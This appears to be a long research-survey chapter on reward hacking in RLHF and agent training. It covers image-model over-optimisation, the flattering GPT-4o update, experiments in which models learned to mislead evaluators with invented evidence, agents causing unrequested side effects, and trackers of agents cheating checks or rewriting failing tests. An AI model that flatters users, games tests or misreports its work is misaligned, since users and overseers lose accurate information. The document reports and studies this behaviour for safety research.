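Over-optimisation is easier to see in pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. One copy learned from HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3. Another learned from an object detector, which checks for the things named in the prompt. A third learned from a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and a fourth from HPS and the detector together.

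Training mostly improved the target score and closely related ones, while others got worse. The copy trained on HPS produced vivid and then oversaturated colours, and its pictures followed the prompts less accurately. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of roughly 3,000 planned steps. Training with the detector and the matching judge led to plain scenes with one object in the middle, where a detector finds it most easily.

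All four copies also drew distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could have prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a distorted picture for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. The best of the existing rewards they tested, ImageReward, was right 68% of the time. If a reward doesn't reliably score distorted pictures lower, training can introduce distortions that don't raise the score themselves but come with something that does.

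The researchers therefore added a check for unrealistic artefacts. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained any, and used the probability of "no" as the score. Software repeatedly reworded the question until the answers best matched the labels on about 200 example pictures. The check picked the clean picture 80% of the time.

They then trained Janus-Pro with and without it, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

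| Rewards used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and artefact check | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, detector and artefact check | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The preference reward alone improved the small model's realism despite the distortions, but reduced the larger model's from 0.55 to 0.47, perhaps because the larger model started out better. The artefact check raised realism for both models and lowered the aesthetic score. Some of that drop may be desirable, since the aesthetic score partly reflected exaggerated colour, but only human judges could determine whether it is.

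### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the overly flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

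According to OpenAI's account, the update included changes to memory and more recent data as well as the new signal from users' thumbs ratings. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

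OpenAI was much less sure about the causes. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. It believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had likely amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said more flatly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

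Whatever the exact cause, the user tests were a weak safeguard. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which partly reflect the same approval that the new signal had trained the model to win. A model that had over-optimised for approval would probably pass them.

This failure also differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured. In their study, the gold labels were correct by definition, and the smaller reward models imitated them imperfectly. Here the ratings themselves were a poor guide to what served users over time, and collecting more of them would not have helped. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight, test for sycophancy before each release, and block a release over behaviour problems even if user tests looked good.

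### Staying close to the starting model

The standard protection is the KL penalty, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Training can also go on too long when the penalty is weak. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on their own reward model, DiT-Reward, with a KL penalty. The average DiT-Reward score climbed from −0.94 to 5.06, but GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of the pictures peaked earlier and then fell. By about step 1,020, faces and objects had become rigid and invented details had accumulated. In a matching run with HPSv3 as the reward, GPT-5's ratings averaged 7.18 out of 10 during training,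 below the original model's 7.29, although Gemini's average rose slightly. By regularly checking the pictures with an outside judge, the developers would have known when to stop.

Developers can also collect new preference pairs and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stay constant, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

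In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues instead changed how GRPO uses the scores. They trace part of the problem to dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. For example, four posters might score 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and four others 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. After the division, both groups have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, although the tiny differences in the second group may be noise. Near-ties therefore affect training as much as clear differences do.

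Their method uses the difference Δr between a picture's score and the group's average, and raises its size to a power:

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

With γ = 1, a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. To keep the updates at a manageable size, the method divides by the spread of the whole batch, not that of each prompt's group. On GenEval, the test of objects, colours, numbers and positions, FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.54 after ordinary training with DanceGRPO and 0.67 with the new method. The much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved only from 0.51 to 0.53. The method reduces the influence of noise, but the generator would still learn to oversaturate its images if the reward model gave such images clearly higher scores.

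### Using several scores at once

Although DiT-Reward and HPSv3 learned from the same preference data, training on HPSv3 led to harsh colours and contrast, while training on DiT-Reward tended to produce muted colours and unrequested faces. Combining rewards with different weaknesses should therefore help, as long as one detects flaws that the other misses. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, adding the detector to HPS made training more stable, but neither reward reliably detected distorted objects, and the distortions remained.

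Training a model to raise one reward can also lower others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model only on CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its caption. After 400 steps the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two scores that predict human preferences had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A developer who trains on a weighted sum of the scores has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and finding good weights takes many training runs.

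The highest achievable score also differs between prompts, and Ba and colleagues argue that weights cannot fix this. A simple hiking icon may never score as highly as a dramatic landscape. If training pushes both towards the same target, the icon may acquire details that raise its score without improving it. They therefore set separate targets for each prompt. The model makes many pictures, and the software keeps a picture unless another beats it on at least one score and at least matches it on the rest. Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards those of the pictures kept. GPT-4o also checks for early signs of damage. If there are any, the software drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model.

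The method won nearly 80% of comparisons judged by people, but only 17.1% of its pictures beat the baseline on all four scores, and 48.0% beat it on two. A method can therefore raise the average on every score while making many pictures worse in some respect.

### Replacing the score with a checklist

A single score does not show why a picture did well. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the image generator added a person to the scene and still received a high score.

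Their alternative is a checklist learned from just 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one picture in a pair and turns the explanation into general rules. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then estimates the probability pⱼ that a picture satisfies rule j. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\, p_j(x, y)$$

The software fits the weights to people's choices with the same logistic loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, plus a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. It keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights, so that satisfying a rule never lowers the score. Then it looks for pairs that the checklist ranks wrongly, has Gemini propose rules to cover them, and fits the weights again, for ten rounds in total.

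On a test with pictures from newer models, the checklist agreed with people 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test data it did worse, at 63.9% against 74.0%. It proved more useful as a training signal for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
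| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Checklist | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Both benchmarks test how well pictures follow their prompts. Training with HPSv3 made the model score lower on UniGenBench++ than it did before training, while training with the checklist improved its scores on both benchmarks. For each of 20 prompts, thirty people also chose the best of four pictures, one from the original model and three from models trained on different rewards. They picked the checklist-trained model's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

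The checklist needs 20 calls to the vision-language model per picture instead of one. Kao and colleagues also point out that the best weights may be different for other kinds of prompt, such as requests for lettering. They trained for at most 500 steps, about half as long as it took for visible damage to appear in Yang and colleagues' runs, so longer training may expose weaknesses in the checklist too. A developer who finds one can at least see which rule is responsible and rewrite it.

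### Correcting one bias at a time

If a chatbot's answers become too long, the obvious correction is to subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The corrected reward was

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

At λ = 4, an answer of 300 tokens loses 12 points and one of 100 tokens loses 4. The experiment compared no correction with λ = 4 and λ = 8, using four training runs for each:

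| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the model's answers, as intended, but also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Dropping expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer, and reward models already tend to score answers lower for including them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have considered the penalty a success.

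The usual tests of reward models cannot catch this, because they score a fixed set of answers and the damage appears in new answers that the policy writes after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same reward model with the same correction can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, even though every score on the fixed answers is identical. For example, a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models, but when those models chose the best of several solutions to school maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

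None of the 30 published corrections that the paper surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. To rule it out, developers would have to apply the corrected reward in best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. They would then have to measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new answers, even the qualities they had not tried to change.

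## Tasks too complex for people to judge

To check an answer, a person must be able to recognise a correct one. That is easy for two sentences about bread, but *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, now deliver results that took hundreds of steps. Suppose the organiser of the piano recital asks an agent to build a website that sells tickets. The organiser may be unable to tell whether the payment code is secure. They may see the finished site but not notice that the agent also emailed a draft to everyone on the mailing list. If they give the job a thumbs-down, that single rating applies to all 150 steps, though nearly all of them may have been fine. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

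### When labels are often wrong

If people often misjudge the payment code, asking more of them helps as long as their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the secure output over the insecure one, and they judge independently, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three people, 68% with five and about 98% with 101. Developers seldom pay 101 people to label one output, but a reward model has a similar averaging effect because it fits its scores to many preference pairs. It ends up scoring the secure output slightly higher.

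Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that most labelers share. Suppose reassuring comments in the code mislead most people, so that they judge such programs correctly only 40% of the time. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so extra labels make the result worse. A reward model trained on these labels scores the insecure version higher, and using it to train the code generator makes insecure code more common.

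An average accuracy of 60% can hide this problem. If people are right 70% of the time about two-thirds of the programs and 40% of the time about the rest, they average 60%. But with enough people, the majority is right about nearly all of the first group and wrong about nearly all of the second, so its accuracy approaches 67% instead of 100%.

### An experiment in which wrong answers became more convincing

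RLHF might teach a model to exploit such a bias. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by today's standards.

One model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. The other model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

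The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. Several people without a time limit had agreed on the answers to the questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's unit tests (34 on average).

The researchers used PPO to train the question-answering model on two rewards. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general chatbot comparisons in Chatbot Arena. No large set of human judgements existed for the programs, so the researchers imitated one. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests.

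| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

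People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Approval of wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs. After training with the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

The student evaluators took at least as much care with the trained model's programs as with the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test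 an evaluator wrote.

The trained model became better at inventing evidence when answering the questions. It supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded outputs for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

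### What a re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) inspected the code behind the experiment and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The models therefore could not check claims and could reward only arguments that sounded right.

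The model in training also received little of the passage, because the software cut it off after 482 tokens, although the model could read 4,096. GPT-4o, given both versions, judged that 86–88% of the shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both networks the whole story, and had the model reason before it answered. As the reward increased, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

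Because they made all three changes at once, they also ran a version that kept the newer model and the reasoning but still withheld the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model learned so little about the questions. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so withholding the text was not enough to reproduce the original decline. They counted only such a fall as reward hacking, which is a narrow definition, because a model whose accuracy stays at chance could still be learning to sound more convincing.

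The original paper's first author defended withholding the passage by saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned withholding the passage.

They did not repeat the study with people or retrain the models that used the task-specific reward or the models that wrote programs. They did find that the software cut off about 30% of the programming problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

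The measurements of people therefore remain valid, since the evaluators did approve more wrong outputs after training. They are good evidence that training with a reward model that cannot check facts can make a model's mistakes more persuasive, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would give the reward model the text. However, some real tasks do resemble the flawed experiment. For example, a recital organiser who cannot read code is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story.

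### What voters do not see

People who judge only the finished product may miss other things too. In autumn 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) gave ten AI agents up to six days to turn the same base model into a chatbot. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code themselves. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared pairs of the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written which.

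The human ratings roughly agreed with the chatbots' progress on 12 standard benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). But the correlations for two competition mathematics tests were 0.10 and −0.30. With ten chatbots, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so these results rule out only a very close match between mathematical skill and ratings.

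The chatbot with the best score on one of those tests came eighth with the voters. It had learned to reason at such length that it reached its limit in 8.6% of answers and had to be asked for a final reply. The voters may have been right to mark it down, because only about 12% of their questions concerned mathematics and a chatbot that often fails to answer is of limited use even if it wins contests.

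Voters usually preferred the longer answer, which won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of this preference was reasonable, since the lowest-rated chatbot often gave answers too short to be helpful.

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training. The ratings of eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to that of NVIDIA's own version of the model, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. The chatbot whose typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens gained the most. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the chatbots that improved most with voters were not the ones that improved most on the benchmarks.

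One chatbot became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a test where lower is safer. People who ask ordinary questions would have no reason to notice, so their votes could not prevent or correct this.

### Three hours to review twelve minutes

An agent's actions are even harder to inspect than its answers. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for judges of long computer tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though it looks like finished work. In one such failure, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the result over 115 steps.

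The typical recording has 121 steps. The 850 recordings last 166 hours in total, or about 12 minutes each, but the company that supplied them says reviewing each one took 3.15 hours over several rounds. The reviewers still could not resolve their doubts about 327 of the 850 supposed successes, which the researchers left out. The researchers did not measure how often two independent reviewers agreed, so it is unclear how reliable the remaining labels are.

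Automatic judges are much cheaper. The best one tested was GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, which could choose which screenshots to open. On the 528 hardest cases, it accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures, an average of 80.9%. On the easier cases, its average was 92.6%.

Judges need to see the whole process. In a separate test, a judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. A judge that saw the instruction and the list of actions, but no screenshots, scored 57.7%.

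Unwanted side effects were the hardest failures to identify. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of the runs that missed their main goal, but only 24.1% of those that reached the goal and also did something harmful. No other judge exceeded 12.1% on the harmful runs, though judges may have rejected some of them for the wrong reason. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one run in which the agent completed the work but posted a status update to a channel for the whole staff. The organiser whose agent emailed a draft website to the mailing list would have the same difficulty identifying the side effect.

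Because people made all the recordings, the test consists of near misses and provides little information about runs in which an agent crashes or repeats itself. Lù and colleagues chose near misses because a quick look at the result does not reveal those failures.

### Agreement on averages, disagreement on single runs

Model judges and people may disagree even about a result that both can see when its quality is partly a matter of taste. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn design files into working websites. An expert compared 135 pairs of these websites, and language models scored them separately.

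On individual runs, the expert and the models barely agreed. The kappa was 0.08 for scores of the finished website and 0.06 for scores of how the agent had worked. If each judge picks each side half the time, a kappa of 0.08 means they agree on 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Over all the runs, however, the expert and the models ranked the same two agents above the third.

Model judges may therefore be good enough to choose between agents but not to train one. Training relies on the score of each run, so although independent errors in those scores would average out, any bias would be amplified.

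The study cannot show whether the model judges were wrong, because a second expert might also have disagreed with the first. The expert's preferences were at least consistent, forming cycles in only 4.2% of cases. The low agreement on how the agents worked is less surprising, since the expert saw only the finished websites.

Comparisons also don't show whether either output is good enough. The expert gave a passing grade to only 60% of the websites that won their comparisons. A preference pair would still label each of the other 40% as the better output.

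### Dividing one verdict among many steps

Even a correct verdict on a long run gives little information about which steps were right or wrong. With a single final reward, GRPO treats every step in an agent's run alike, as it does every token in an answer. Suppose an agent gets each of 121 steps right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. It succeeds in about 30% of its runs (0.99¹²¹). A failed run contains fewer than two mistakes on average, but training on that run makes all 121 steps less likely.

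The undeserved blame averages out over enough runs, but long runs are slow and expensive to collect. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, while identifying the first wrong step among 121 can take about seven bits. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that such sparse, hard-to-check rewards can make training on long tasks stall or collapse.

Developers can try to give each step its own credit. Let Vₜ be the probability that the run will eventually succeed, given everything up to step t. The credit for that step is the change it made:

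$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Suppose the ticket website has a 60% chance of working before the agent chooses a payment service and a 20% chance afterwards. That choice gets a credit of −0.4, and the sensible steps around it get about zero. The credits for the whole run add up to the final result (1 if the website works, 0 if it doesn't) minus the chance of success at the start.

Vₜ is hard to estimate. One method is to restart the agent from the same point several times and count how often it succeeds. For a run of 121 steps, eight restarts after each step, with about 60 steps left on average, take about 58,000 further steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls this impractical for long tasks. The alternative is to train a network to predict success from an unfinished run, but the paper found that these predictions can become unreliable when developers change the agent or the software around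 it.

It is cheaper to divide the task into stages that a program can check. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this for long programming projects. Each stage has its own tests and earns a reward of 1 or 0. Most stages also repeat tests from earlier ones, so an agent generally cannot pass by breaking what it built before. Where the aim is to make a program faster, the reward is

$$r_k = c\,v$$

Here c is 1 if the program's results are still correct, and v is 1 if the program is faster than a reference solution. A fast program with wrong results gets no reward.

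People can mark stages too, as an operator does by rewinding a robot to the moment before its mistake. In *LH-Bench*, experts wrote criteria for four stages of building a website, such as whether the agent recorded the design's colours and fonts before it started on the components. Three model judges agreed with one another more when they used these criteria (an average kappa of 0.60) than when they used criteria written by a language model (0.46).

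Gupta and Chandwani attribute the improvement to the experts' knowledge, but some of it may have come from the experts' list having four criteria instead of eight. Judges that agree with one another may still share a bias.

### Judges that use the product

People usually judge a website by clicking through it, while many automatic judges only read its code. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent operate each website for up to 30 actions, then gave a judge a recording of the session as well as the code. The paper compared the judge's verdicts with people's choices on 6,858 pairs of websites.

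Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the choices from the code alone. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding the recording raised it to 69.1%. The extra evidence did not significantly improve the predictions of a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Letting the judge play the game helped more with questions that have a definite answer. The researchers turned users' complaints about computer games into requirements, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms. A judge that played the game was right about 81.6% of the requirements, compared with 77.0% for one that only read the code. Most of the improvement came from finding more of the broken features, 71.1% compared with 63.0%.

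Chi and colleagues also trained a small model to write websites, using a reward model that was given recordings but no code. The small model wrote 35.7% less code than one trained with a reward model that was given only code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3%. An automatic judge rated the quality of the two models' working websites about equally.

Such a judge could click the button for buying tickets and tell the organiser whether it works, but not whether the payment is secure. A reward model trained on people's choices between websites would not learn this either, because those people used the websites for at most ten minutes before choosing.

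### Feedback that names the fault

A written critique can help when a score is too vague to show what is wrong. Chi and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.6 Luna repair broken games in five rounds and assess its own work after each one. Luna repaired 55.4% of the broken requirements when it only read the code, and 75.5% when it also played the game. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, judged which repairs had worked. The advantage of playing remained when Sol judged the repairs from the code alone, so it did not arise only because both models checked the repairs by playing.

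This result concerns critiques that a model writes for itself, so it doesn't show that a critique would help a person notice an error they had missed. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested aids for human evaluators on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model has trouble recognising corrections it could not have made itself. Its critiques may therefore miss the errors in its own answers.

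Agents seem to benefit from precise error messages. In *LH-Bench*, they recovered from 415 of 590 errors. The rate was above 85% for mistakes that software describes exactly, such as faulty syntax, but they recovered from only one of six configuration errors. Some of these kinds of error may also be harder to repair than others. Gupta and Chandwani credit structured feedback for much of the recovery, but their comparison of agents doesn't support this well. Codex, the only one of the three agents that did not automatically receive such feedback after previewing a website, had the highest recovery rate, 74.0%.

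### Automatic checks and cheating

Verifiable rewards avoid human judgement, but their reliability depends on how much the check covers. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding the model when its programs passed two simple tests taught it to write wrong programs that looked right, while rewarding it only when they passed all the tests made more of its programs correct.

Even a large set of tests can be wrong. *Before the Rollout Ends* cites studies in which tests accepted faulty programs and rejected good ones, and another that found a gap between passing the tests and doing what the user intended. Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for today's coding agents, checking a complex program reliably has become harder than writing one. The team found that checks designed against particular exploits suppress reward hacking. But it concludes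 that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep revising their checks.

Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios where an agent can score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

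Low rates of cheating still add up because, according to Gray Swan, agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If the opportunities are independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred of them. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest rate, and 78% for Grok. The two tests use different scenarios, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but both show large differences between models from different developers.

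Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training that rewards them for passing a check, whether or not they have done the task. IT Brew's article also links cheating to verifiable rewards. This is plausible, but both tests measure finished models, so they don't show how much of the cheating comes from this kind of training. The low rates show that a developer can produce a highly capable agent that rarely cheats in these scenarios.

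Cheating does the most harm when people rely on automatic checks because they can't judge the work themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that cheating could mislead users on tasks whose success is hard to verify. If the agent building the ticket website rewrites a failing payment test so that it passes, the organiser sees the same report of success as if the payments worked.
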